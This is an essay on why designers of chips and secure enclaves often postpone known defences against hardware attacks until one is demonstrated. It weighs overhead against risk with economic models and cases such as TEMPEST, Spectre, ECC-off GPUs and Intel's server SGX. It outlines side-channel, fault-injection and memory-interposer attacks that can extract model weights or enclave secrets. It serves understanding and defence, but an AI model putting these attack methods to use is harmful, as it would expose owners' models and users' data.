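# Why defences against hardware attacks often wait for a demonstrated attack

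## Hardware attacks, their defences and what the defences cost

A hardware attack exploits the physical or timing behaviour of a machine. In normal use, transistors, wires and memory cells draw current, give off radio waves, take longer over some tasks than others and interfere with their neighbours. Most computer break-ins, by contrast, depend on a mistake in software, which a programmer can correct. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can simply remove the weaknesses that hardware attacks exploit, because they come with the hardware. Designers can instead add a defence, which is any change to hardware, software or training that makes an attack fail or require more resources.

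Many of these defences are old. Power filters that stop an attacker from tampering with a chip's voltage had existed for 20 years when *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) reviewed the field. But a defence usually slows a system down or enlarges a chip from the start, while the attack may still be theoretical. Designers therefore often wait until someone demonstrates the attack. Whether they do this as a rule, and whether they are wrong to, depends on what attackers can gain and what drawbacks the defences have.

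### Observing a machine and disturbing it

Some attackers only observe the hardware through a side channel, an unintended signal such as power use, radio emission, timing or packet size that reveals what a computation handles. For example, the current a circuit draws depends on how many of its bits switch, and so on the data. An attacker with a probe on the power line records a trace, the signal during one run of the computation. A single trace from a chip running a neural network can show where one layer ends and the next begins, because each kind of layer draws power in its own pattern. To recover exact numbers, the attacker compares many traces with the power use predicted for each candidate value, a method known as correlation power analysis.

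Timing attacks need no physical probe, because two programs on one processor often share its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. In Prime+Probe, the attacker's program fills part of the cache with its own data, waits while the victim's program runs, then reads its data back and times each read. A slow read means that the victim's program used that part of the cache and pushed the attacker's data out. Many rounds of this give the attacker a record of the victim's memory use. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe how much such a record can reveal about a network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. A 2020 attack named Cache Telepathy used Prime+Probe and a related technique to cut the possible architectures for VGG-16, a well-known image-recognition network, from 5.4 trillion to 16.

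Other attackers disturb the machine's operation. They can briefly upset its clock or power supply so that a circuit reads a result before it is ready, or aim a laser or an electromagnetic pulse at a chip to flip stored bits. Rowhammer flips bits in memory through software alone, by repeatedly activating physically adjacent rows. Neural networks tolerate much random error, so an attacker usually has to choose the target carefully. Lee and colleagues cite work in which 10 to 20 well-chosen bit flips reduced a network to random guessing. They also cite an experiment in which an attacker with no knowledge of the network significantly degraded its accuracy by causing glitches in 0.1% of clock cycles.

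Hardware attacks have traditionally targeted encryption keys, which are short, typically 128 or 256 bits, and unlock everything they protect. A network's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes, are far larger and can run to billions of values. A team interviewed 32 experts for RAND, a US research organisation, about the theft of weights from leading AI companies (RAND, 2024). The team reports that many specialists think it is infeasible to leak a full set of weights directly through a side channel, because the weights are so large and the channel is so slow. The same channel could still leak the key that decrypts the weights, which would be just as useful to a thief.

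Users' text is also at risk, and Mohammadi and colleagues list two papers from 2025 on recovering language-model text through processor caches. Disturbing the hardware mostly corrupts results, but it can also help an attacker reach secrets. *GPUThor* (2026) considers an attacker with an ordinary account on a machine with a GPU (a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most neural networks). The attacker can try to gain full control of the machine by flipping bits in the tables that control access to the GPU's memory.

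### Why neural networks became targets

Weights are expensive to produce. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids both costs. According to RAND, the thief then needs only two more things: the architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

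Models also run on hardware that attackers can reach. Cloud companies rent the same processors and GPUs to many customers, any of whom may be an attacker. Cameras, drones and cars run models too, and an attacker can buy the device, open it and attach a probe. Mohammadi and colleagues add that the makers of this hardware have historically designed it for speed, with little thought for side channels.

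The theft is still difficult, and Lee and colleagues give several reasons why a network is a harder target than an encryption chip. Many arithmetic units work at once, so their signals blur together. A network also has far more secret values to recover. Encryption follows published standards, so an attacker can calculate in advance what a given key should look like in a trace, whereas every network is different. Researchers who tried to read the weights out of a commercial chip of unknown design did not fully succeed, even with very basic networks. Many attacks recover only the network's architecture. A chip designer reading this literature in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the threat to weights was real but distant, and defences against such threats are the easiest to postpone.

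### The main families of defence

Masking splits each secret value into random shares, so that no single intermediate value reveals it. Suppose the secret is 42 and sums wrap around at 100. The chip might store 77 and 65, which add up to 142 and wrap around to 42, and it would pick a different pair next time. Each share alone is a random number, so the power the chip uses to process it carries no information about the secret.

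Hiding obscures the signal without splitting the values. A designer can add electrical noise, run the operations in a random order, or build circuits that switch the same number of bits regardless of the data. Adding noise is the simplest, but it uses extra energy, and an attacker can average out some of the noise by collecting more traces.

Constant-time code takes equally long whatever the secret is. On some small processors, the time taken by a common neural network step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, depends on the input number and so leaks information about it. A dedicated circuit that takes a fixed number of cycles prevents this leak, although an attacker can still time a whole layer.

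Separating users stops one customer's program from affecting or measuring another's. With a partitioned cache, an attacker using Prime+Probe finds only their own data. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, notes that redesigned caches are robust but can't be used until processor makers adopt them.

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that are used to detect and repair a limited number of flipped bits in memory. A stronger defence encrypts the data and keeps a cryptographic hash for each block, a short value computed from the block's contents, so that a tampered block no longer matches its hash.

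No family of defences protects against every attack. Encrypted memory, for example, still exposes which addresses a chip reads and in what order. Lee and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct a network's architecture from that pattern alone.

### Overhead

A defence's overhead is the extra time, energy, chip area or memory it uses, or the accuracy it loses, while no attack is happening. It varies widely. At the low end, Lee and colleagues describe a sensor for clock and electromagnetic glitches that adds 5.9% to a chip's area. The sensor runs a small cipher in a loop and raises an alarm if the result is wrong. In testing, it caught all 3 million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic ones. At the high end, a strong form of masking with three shares raised the energy use of a neural-network chip 37.9-fold. A redesign cut this to 5.5-fold, with 64% more area, partly by restricting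 the weights to powers of two. These figures come mostly from small networks on experimental chips, and Lee and colleagues warn against assuming they carry over to large networks.

ECC on a GPU has relatively low overhead. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that on the A6000, an Nvidia workstation GPU, turning on ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used 6.5% of the memory for the extra bits.

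A few per cent sounds negligible until someone multiplies it by a fleet. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median rental price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for GPUs released between 2020 and 2023. Take a company that rents 10,000 of them all year round:

- 10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $1.60 comes to about $140 million a year.
- If a defence makes every job take 5% longer, the same work needs 5% more GPU-hours, which adds about $7 million a year.

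With the newest chips, at a median of $5.45 an hour, the extra cost is about $24 million. The largest buyers spend far more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Five per cent of that would be $2 billion. This overstates the cost of any real defence, since no single defence would slow down everything the money buys, but it explains why engineers argue over single percentage points. The company pays the overhead every year, whether or not it is attacked.

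### From a known defence to one in use

Put together, these costs suggest a sequence of five steps:

1. Researchers or engineers know a defence.
2. Designers leave it out.
3. Somebody shows a working attack.
4. Vendors or their customers adopt the defence.
5. They tune it to reduce the overhead, or an attacker breaks it.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2020) argue in *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* that the second step has an economic explanation, which is that technical solutions exist but the companies and users who could apply them avoid paying for them. The sequence still has to be tested, however, and one of the earliest recorded cases fits it badly.

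During the Second World War, the US military encrypted its teletypewriter messages with a mixing device from Bell Telephone. A researcher at Bell's laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab jumped each time the machine stepped, and found that the jumps revealed the message. *TEMPEST*, an internal history from the US National Security Agency, describes what followed. (Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, attributes it to Jeffrey Friedman and dates it to summer 1972.) Bell warned the Army's Signal Corps, whose officers reportedly replied that there was a war on and that Bell should prove the danger. Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from a Signal Corps code room in New York and recorded signals for an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the text.

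That convinced the Signal Corps, and within about six months Bell had three remedies: shielding, filters and "masking", which here meant drowning the signal in other signals. But the modified machine needed a near-total enclosure, overheated and was hard to maintain, and the Army would have had to send every existing machine back for rebuilding. The Signal Corps turned it down and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. Taken literally, that zone would not have reached Bell's own listening post. The problem was then forgotten until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951. This time the agencies installed filters at once, which worked fairly well on the wires but did nothing about the radio waves.

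The attack came before the defence, and a successful demonstration was not enough to get the defence adopted. The deciding factor was how hard it was to retrofit the defence to products already in the field.

Software developers are a different kind of exception. *A Survey of Microarchitectural Side-channel Vulnerabilities, Attacks and Defenses in Cryptography* (2021) traces the repairs to two widely used encryption libraries. Their developers once patched the code only after someone revealed a flaw. More recently, they have strengthened it without evidence of a particular weakness. This may be mostly because a software library is much easier to change than a chip, but the case does show that people can learn to add defences before a flaw is revealed.

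Testing the sequence also requires distinguishing three stages that "adopted" could refer to. A defence is known once somebody has published or built it, available once customers can buy a product that contains it, and on by default once the product ships with it enabled. The last stage matters because most customers never change the setting. ECC on Nvidia's workstation GPUs was known and available for years, but *GPUBreach* (2026) reports two cloud providers that rented out such GPUs with ECC off by default. Their customers ran without it unless they went looking for the setting. Turning ECC on does not remove the risk either, since *GPUThor*, published in September 2026, describes a Rowhammer attack on GPUs with ECC enabled.

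## Why designers leave a known defence out

The two cloud providers that rented out GPUs with ECC off gained a few per cent in speed and some extra memory on every job, but accepted the risk of an attack that might never happen. Designers who leave a defence out of a chip make the same trade, and a short calculation shows when it is worthwhile.

### A comparison over one year

Suppose a company has to decide at the start of a year whether to add a defence. Four quantities matter:

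- *c* is the overhead for the year.
- *p* is the chance that a practical attack appears during the year.
- *L* is the loss the company suffers before it has a fix in place.
- *R* is the cost of a retrofit, which means adding the defence to a product that the company has already designed, sold or deployed.

If the company adds the defence now, it pays *c* whatever happens. If it waits, it usually pays nothing, but with probability *p* it pays *L* + *R*. Waiting therefore costs *p*(*L* + *R*) on average, and it is the cheaper choice when

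*c* > *p*(*L* + *R*).

In an invented example, a company spends $100 million a year on computing and a defence has an overhead of 10%, so *c* is $10 million. When *p* is 5%, waiting is cheaper only if *L* + *R* is below $200 million, because 5% of $200 million is $10 million. Equivalently, an attack with a 5% chance each year takes an average of 20 years to arrive, and 20 years of overhead cost $200 million.

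This assumes the defence stops every attack. If it would stop only half, the break-even point doubles to $400 million. The calculation also treats a 5% chance of losing $200 million as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. A company that would go bankrupt from such a loss should add the defence even if its potential loss is well below the break-even point.

Some designers never calculate whether a defence is worthwhile, because they have already left the attack out of their threat model, their stated assumptions about what an attacker can do.

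### When nobody knows the probability

Engineers can measure *c* on a test machine before the product ships. They can't measure *p* for an attack that nobody has shown yet, and the answer depends heavily on it. With the overhead fixed at $10 million, the break-even point moves as follows:

| Chance of an attack in the year (*p*) | Waiting is cheaper if *L* + *R* is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion |
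| 2% | $500 million |
| 5% | $200 million |
| 10% | $100 million |
| 20% | $50 million |

Suppose the company puts *L* + *R* at $300 million. The two choices then cost the same when *p* is about 3.3%. An engineer who thinks the chance is 2% will recommend waiting and a colleague who thinks it is 5% will recommend the defence, and neither can prove the other wrong.

The company could average the estimates. If it considers 1% and 20% equally likely, it should act as though *p* were 10.5%, which puts the break-even point at about $95 million. That average is enough if the company can decide only once, but if it can decide again when it knows more, its doubt about *p* becomes a reason to wait.

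The loss is hard to estimate too. Gordon (2007), in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, told a subcommittee of the US Congress that the most important losses from a breach come from legal liability and from customers who quietly leave, and companies rarely have data on either. Good security makes estimating harder, since a company that prevents breaches never sees what they would have cost. Executives would also rather spend money to raise revenue than to avoid losses. Gordon did not accept these difficulties as an excuse for making no estimate, but he said it is often best to defer certain investments.

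### Waiting in order to learn

That advice comes from the theory of real options. A real option is the opportunity, without the obligation, to make, postpone or abandon an investment. Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied the idea to computer security in 2003 and called the result a "wait-and-see" approach. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) repeats the 2003 example in full.

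An imaginary company can hire a security consultancy for the rest of the year for $1 million, with no refund. The consultancy would prevent either $200,000 or $40,000 a month in losses from breaches, and the company considers the two equally likely. After one month, the company will know which figure is right, and it can still hire the consultancy then for the same $1 million.

- If it hires at once, it gains $1.4 million over the year if breaches are severe and loses $520,000 if they are mild. The average is a gain of $440,000.
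- If it waits a month, it gains $1.2 million if breaches are severe. If they are mild, it hires nobody and gains nothing. The average is a gain of $600,000.

Waiting is worth $160,000 more, even though the company knowingly leaves itself open to attack for a month. The delay costs it $200,000 if breaches are severe but saves it $520,000 if they are mild. The option to wait becomes more valuable as the uncertainty grows and as the money becomes harder to recover. Both conditions are common in hardware, because nobody knows whether a theoretical attack will become practical, and a chipmaker can't recover what it spent on circuits already built into a chip.

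Gordon and colleagues then changed one detail, supposing that the company belongs to a group of similar firms that tell each other about their breaches. This gives it a forecast that is right 85% of the time. The company can hire at once when the forecast is bad and wait when it is good, which raises the average gain to $646,000. The forecast is worth acting on only if it is right more than about 72% of the time. A partial attack on a small laboratory chip could give a hardware designer such a forecast. It is an unreliable sign of what attackers will manage later, but it comes while the design can still change.

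Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. Gordon and colleagues studied four that had suffered major breaches (Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase) and concluded that companies raise their security spending immediately and significantly after a breach. Target, a US retail chain, discovered its breach in December 2013. It then told investors that it would speed up a "previously planned" investment of about $100 million in chip-enabled payment cards and card readers, so it already knew about the defence before the breach. However, the study covered only companies that had been breached, so it would have missed any that invested early and stayed safe.

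The same case studies found that breaches often hurt a company's earnings for the year but usually had no significant long-term effect on measures such as its share price. If that holds generally, *L* is smaller than security engineers tend to think, at least for the company.

### Waiting to see where the attacker goes

The consultancy example involves one decision about one service, but a chip designer faces many possible attacks and can't afford to defend against them all. Böhme and Moore (2010) built a model of this problem, which they call the iterated weakest link.

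In their model, a defender protects an asset worth $1 million against 25 possible threats, each with its own defence. The defender knows what every defence costs but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost to carry out, which the attacker knows exactly. In each round, the defender chooses which defences to pay for, and the attacker then uses the cheapest attack still available, if it is profitable. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

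Böhme and Moore compared a defender who must choose all defences at the start with one who can add more after each round:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Single choice: defences | Single choice: rounds with an attack | Repeated choice: defences at the start | Repeated choice: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
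| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

When uncertainty is moderate, a defender who can add defences later starts with fewer and suffers more attacks. The return on security spending nevertheless rises from 31.2% to 52.8%, because the defender does not pay for defences against attacks that nobody would have tried. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are side effects of a sensible strategy, and that reporters are too quick to treat them as engineering failures.

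When uncertainty is high, a defender in the model who can invest only once buys none of the 25 defences, because they can't tell which will matter. But a defender who can invest again later still buys seven at the start. The best strategy in the model is to block the most likely attacks early and wait on the rest.

British banks had a similar experience with payment cards. When they replaced signatures with chips and PINs, they correctly expected less fraud in shops. They did not foresee how quickly criminals would turn to using cloned cards at foreign cash machines and making purchases that don't require presenting a card. Many banks then began to issue card readers that check the PIN for online transactions.

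Rubinstein, Sundararajan and colleagues (2009) reached a compatible result while making worst-case assumptions about the attacker. They showed that a defender who only reacts can do about as well as one who plans ahead, as long as the reactive defender learns from all past attacks and does not overreact to the latest one. In their model, this holds if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can move money and staff from one defence to another without penalty.

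Defenders can also learn about attacks without suffering them. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model to include security work that developers do before release. In the extended model, this work reduces the defender's uncertainty about where the weaknesses are and makes attacks more expensive.

### Why hardware fits these models badly

In all of these models, the defender can respond soon after learning of the danger. The imaginary company hires its consultants after a month, and Böhme and Moore's defender adds the missing defence in the next round. But a chipmaker would have to redesign the chip, manufacture it and persuade customers to replace the old one.

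In the consultancy example, if the company still learns the truth after one month but the consultants then need two more months before they can prevent anything, the average gain from waiting falls from $600,000 to $400,000. That is less than the $440,000 from hiring at once. The gain from waiting also falls to $400,000 if there is no such delay but the consultants charge latecomers $1.4 million instead of $1 million. So a two-month delay or a 40% surcharge is enough to make hiring at once the better choice, and both are modest for a hardware retrofit.

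A slower fix means a larger *L* in the one-year formula. Hastings and Sethumadhavan write that software developers typically release a patch within 90 days of discovering a flaw. Suppose a flaw costs a company $10 million a month while it stays open. A 90-day patch would limit the loss to about $30 million. A three-year wait for new hardware would raise the loss to $360 million. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of attack, only the software company should wait.

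Sometimes designers have no good defence to add. The Spectre attack, announced in early 2018, exploits speculative execution, in which a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts that work early. Two years later, Hastings and Sethumadhavan knew of only one fail-safe defence, which was to turn speculation off entirely and lose much of the processor's speed.

The models also assume that the defender notices attacks. A shop finds out about card fraud when customers complain, but someone who records a chip's radio emissions takes nothing that the owner will miss. Hastings and Sethumadhavan describe Spectre and the related attack Meltdown as essentially silent to the victim. A designer can therefore go years without seeing an attack and still learn very little about *p*. Demonstrations by researchers matter so much in this field partly because they are often the only visible evidence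 that an attack works.

Even so, it doesn't always follow that a company should pay for every defence at the start. Hardware designers don't know for certain which attacks will become practical, and a defence against one that never does is wasted. This uncertainty makes it valuable to keep a later fix cheap. Nvidia, for example, included ECC on its workstation GPUs but left it off. A designer who does this pays for some of the defence early and can respond to an attack within days.

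### Who pays and who suffers the loss

So far, a single company has paid for the defence and suffered the loss. In practice, the two often fall on different people.

Suppose a defence costs $10 million, an attack would cause $250 million in losses, and a retrofit would cost $50 million. With a 5% chance of attack, waiting costs $15 million a year on average, so the defence is worth buying. But if the company's customers would bear four-fifths of the losses, the company would bear only $50 million, plus the retrofit. Waiting then costs the company $5 million a year on average, so it rationally leaves the defence out, even though the company and its customers together would be better off with it.

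The executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little or no thought to losses that fall on others. Who bears the overhead of a defence and who bears the loss from an attack also varies across the systems that run neural networks. A developer that runs its own model bears the overhead and would suffer directly if someone stole the weights, so the simple formula fits it fairly well. The formula fits less well when an attacker reads users' conversations, because the developer bears the overhead while the users lose their privacy. On a rented GPU, the provider chooses whether ECC is on by default, and the customer bears either the slowdown or the risk.

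Customers could in theory correct this by paying more for secure products, but they can't measure security the way they can measure speed. A buyer can time the same program on two processors, but has no comparable test of how well each one resists a side-channel attack. Hastings and Sethumadhavan compare this to the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer a price somewhere in between, and owners of good cars refuse to sell, until mostly bad cars are left. Similarly, a chipmaker that adds a defence that slows its chips or makes them more expensive to produce can't charge extra for it, and loses sales to faster or cheaper competitors.

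Competition discourages companies from adopting a defence before their rivals do. Two chipmakers might each have a defence that would slow their processors by 5%. If both adopted it, customers would be safer and neither company would be at a disadvantage. But each company's chip would be faster without the defence, so each has a reason to leave it out whatever the other does. An industry body can solve this by setting a common standard. Memory makers have such a body, JEDEC, but processor makers had no equivalent when Hastings and Sethumadhavan wrote, and the pair expected Spectre to remain unsolved for that reason.

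Unlike Spectre, which was announced at the same time, Meltdown affected Intel but not AMD, its chief rival in desktop and server processors. The mainstream news covered it, so even buyers who understood little about processors could see that only one of the two brands had the problem. Before the end of 2018, Intel had announced new processors with a fix built into the silicon. Buyers seem to reward security in the rare cases where they can see a difference between products.

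These incentives and the economic models are competing explanations for the same behaviour. When a company leaves out a known defence, it may be passing the risk on to its customers, or it may not know which defence it needs. Böhme and Moore stress that uncertainty alone can lead to low spending, even if the defender bears the whole loss. They add that their model ignores the costs to the public, so government action may still be needed even when a strategy suits the company.

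### What the research literature can tell a designer

A designer who wants a better estimate of *p* can read the published research, but much of it is about attacks. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and, after removing duplicates, found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

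That overall figure depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review of attacks that fool a model without access to its internals cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on methods for proving that small changes to an input can't alter a network's answer, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. If a paper is counted once for each review it appears in, the overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers is 1.40 to 1. Leaving out the first review lowers it to 1.10 to 1.

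Most of the 16 reviews also have little to do with hardware. The most relevant is Horváth, Lauret and colleagues' (2024) review of how neural networks can be extracted through physical side channels. It cites 70 attack papers and 16 defence papers, a ratio of 4.38 to 1. A designer worried about this kind of theft has far fewer tested defences to choose from than demonstrated attacks to read about.

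Zhang attributes the imbalance partly to different standards of proof. An attack can be published if it works once, on one version of one model, under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work across many models without slowing them down much, and to survive attackers who know how it works and adapt to it. Cost also matters, because a university laboratory can mount a side-channel attack with fairly accessible equipment, while a defence may require a new chip.

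Attack papers can make a threat look more practical than it is, so a designer has some reason to discount them when estimating *p*. The shortage of tested defences also makes it harder to know whether accepting the overhead would bring any protection.

The main objection to such counts is that companies may use defences they never publish. Researchers gain a publication by breaking a product, but a company has little reason to explain how it protects one. Zhang quotes another review, in which Nayan and colleagues (2024) said they were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of model theft. Zhang acknowledges that this doesn't prove that no such defences exist. The counts measure what reviewers chose to cite, so we can't tell from them how many products are protected.

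Zhang also considers the view that the shortage of papers doesn't matter, because many defences already exist and companies struggle to use them. These defences reduce performance, add cost, or require changes to hardware and working practices. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas but argues that private engineering doesn't give the field a shared understanding of what works. Physical side channels seem to have both problems, since the literature contains few defences and those few are expensive.

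### Losses that a later fix cannot undo

The strongest argument against waiting is that a successful attack can do permanent damage. In the economic models, the defender loses some money, adds the missing defence and carries on. A company whose encryption key leaks can similarly replace it. But if someone copies a network's weights, the owner can't get the copy back, and adding the defence afterwards protects only the next model.

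In *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, a 2025 press release from North Carolina State University, Aydin Aysu, a security researcher there, argues that developers need to adopt defences now because adopting them after an attacker has extracted a network's weights is "too late". The release concerns cryptanalytic extraction, in which an attacker calculates the weights from the network's answers to chosen inputs. Aysu, who helped to invent the defence it announces, also says that such attacks are already happening, but the release gives no example of a thief using one against a commercial model. The point about timing doesn't depend on whether the attacks have begun or on who invented the defence, and it applies equally to weights stolen through a side channel.

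In the consultancy example, waiting was better because a month of severe breaches cost only $200,000. If the thieves took something irreplaceable, so that the first month of severe breaches cost $520,000 instead, waiting and hiring at once would be equally good. With any larger loss, the company should hire at once. The decision depends on whether the expense the company can't recover if it hires is larger than the loss it can't recover if it waits.

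Although the theft of a model can't be undone, the owner's loss is limited. The owner keeps the original and can go on selling access to it, and the stolen copy loses commercial value as better models appear. But the thief may use the model to cause harm, much of which would fall on people other than the owner.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's research computing cost $5 billion in 2024 and that its final training runs cost about $500 million. As a rough illustration, if a theft would cost the owner as much as the final training runs, a defence that added 10% to the whole research computing bill would cost $500 million a year and would not be worth buying however likely the theft was. A defence that added 0.5% would cost $25 million a year and would be worth buying if the yearly chance of theft were above 5%. Irreversibility makes a strong case for cheap defences, or for expensive ones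 that a company can limit to the few machines that need them.

The defence that Aysu and Ashley Kurian developed changes how a developer trains the network. It adds nothing to the time or chip area needed to run the network, and it altered accuracy by less than 1% in their tests. A developer who plans for it before training therefore gives up very little, but one who waits for an attack has to train the network again, and someone else may already have the weights by then.

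## How an attack is ruled out of scope: encrypted memory in secure enclaves

When a company leaves an attack out of its threat model, it states in its documents that the product doesn't defend against it. If somebody later carries out the attack, the product has still worked as described. Intel ruled out an attack this way in 2021 for the encrypted memory of its server processors. It had already built a defence against the attack into its PC processors, but left it out of the server processors to gain memory and speed.

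### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that other software, even the operating system, can't read. The processor blocks other programs from accessing the enclave's memory and, in many designs, encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. Intel's first version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects part of a program. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, describe its aim as keeping a computation secret and correct even if all the privileged software on the machine is malicious. Two newer designs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents.

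A remote customer needs proof that the enclave is real. In remote attestation, the processor produces a report on the code it has loaded and on its own security status. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. The customer checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer and sends confidential data only if everything matches. Anyone who obtains the signing key can therefore forge the proof.

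AI companies can use enclaves to protect model weights and users' prompts. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can encrypt the weights and release the key only to an enclave that passes attestation. Users can send their prompts to an enclave that the server's operator can't see into. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp relies on attestation, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk dates Nvidia's H100, a GPU with its own confidential mode, to 2023. By 2024, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were promoting enclaves for AI work.

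### How early SGX protected memory

Main memory sits on separate modules, so an enclave's data has to travel over connections that anyone who opens the machine can reach. Early SGX protected the data in three ways:

1. The processor encrypted each block of data on its way out and decrypted it on its way back.
2. It stored a code with each block, a hash made with a secret key, which an altered block no longer matched.
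3. It kept a tree of counters to detect old data.

The third layer is needed because the first two can't stop a replay. Suppose an enclave allows three guesses at a PIN and keeps a count of wrong guesses in memory. An attacker copies the encrypted block and its code while the count is 0, guesses three times, and then puts both back. The old block and code still match, so the enclave allows three more guesses.

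Early SGX prevented this by giving each block a counter that went up with every write and including the counter in the code. An old block then failed the check, because its code had been computed with an old counter value. But there were too many counters to keep on the chip, so most of them sat in the same exposed memory, where an attacker could replay them too. SGX therefore protected each group of counters with another counter, protected those with counters further up, and so on to a top layer inside the processor. To roll back one block, an attacker would have had to roll back every counter above it, including the one on the chip.

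Early SGX also varied the encryption with every write, so the same data written to the same address looked different each time (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

### What the tree cost, and what Intel removed

The tree took up memory and slowed the processor, because reading one block could require fetching several counters first. *Security, Performance and Energy Trade-offs of Hardware-assisted Memory Protection Mechanisms*, a 2019 comparison of SGX with AMD's equivalent, cites earlier measurements in which the overhead was acceptable for programs that read memory in order but reached a factor of 10 for programs that jumped between addresses. SGX protected only 128 MiB, of which applications could use 93.5 MiB. At two bytes per weight, that holds about 49 million weights. A fairly small language model with 8 billion weights needs more than 160 times as much memory.

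*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), first published by Intel in March 2021, describes how the company's engineers got around the limit on protected memory. They considered two ways to protect more memory with the same design. Storing more counters on the chip would increase the protected memory only in proportion. Adding a level to the tree would multiply it by eight but require more fetches. The server version eventually protected up to 512 GB, according to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025). That is 4,096 times 128 MB, so the old design would have needed either 4,096 times the counter storage on the chip or four more levels (8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096).

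Intel removed the tree instead and kept the encryption, which adds only a small delay to each memory operation. The tree had also blocked some software attacks, and Intel replaced that protection. Malicious software can sometimes make two addresses lead to the same place in memory (aliasing) and so reach an enclave's data through an unprotected address. To guard against this, server SGX uses a spare bit in the ECC memory to mark data that an enclave has written, and trusted firmware checks for aliases when the machine starts.

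Intel did not replace the protection against someone with physical access to the hardware. A table in the paper lists server SGX as offering no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. It lists confidentiality as "Yes", with a note that this holds only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once, not as it changes.

The trade was reasonable engineering. Few customers could have used an enclave too small for their data, and a locked data centre already keeps most attackers away from the memory modules. But the hardware owner's staff can open the machine most easily. According to the same paper, one reason to build server enclaves is that the owners of cloud hardware would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us".

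### What repeated encryption gives away

Without the counters, server SGX uses deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (encrypted data) until the key changes. TDX and SEV-SNP also encrypt this way. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) calls the method a codebook and acknowledges that an attacker who sees the ciphertext repeatedly can build a dictionary from it.

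Suppose a medical program stores a test result as 0 or 1 in an otherwise empty 16-byte block. The ciphertext at that address can then take only two forms. An attacker who watches the memory can see when the result changes, and one who learns which form stands for 1 can read every later result without finding the key. Programs often store only a handful of different values in any one place, even though a 16-byte block can hold more than 10<sup>38</sup>, far too many to list.

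Secret keys can leak in the same way. Signing software often looks up numbers in a small table, and which entries it reads depends on the key. If the attacker can recognise each entry by its ciphertext, the sequence of lookups reveals the key. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because the attacker compares ciphertexts rather than timing the code. Neural networks are also vulnerable. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted a model's weights through a ciphertext side channel.

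Programmers can add random values to sensitive data before storing it. Intel warns that adding a random value only once just makes the attacker's dictionary larger. The value has to change with every write, which takes extra storage, so the customer's software takes on part of the overhead that Intel removed from the hardware.

### Three attacks in 2025

Researchers had attacked enclaves through the memory bus before, for example in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019). But the equipment for such attacks reportedly cost around $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves often argued that the attacks were possible only in a laboratory.

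In autumn 2025, two groups demonstrated three much cheaper attacks. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker has to open the machine to install it and also control the machine's ordinary software, as a dishonest operator already does.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to create memory aliases while the machine is running, after the firmware has finished its check. Intel says this let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros. The attack also works against AMD's SEV. AMD had recently added checks to its firmware after the same researchers' earlier aliasing attack, BadRAM, but TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks, reports that Battering RAM defeats those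 checks.

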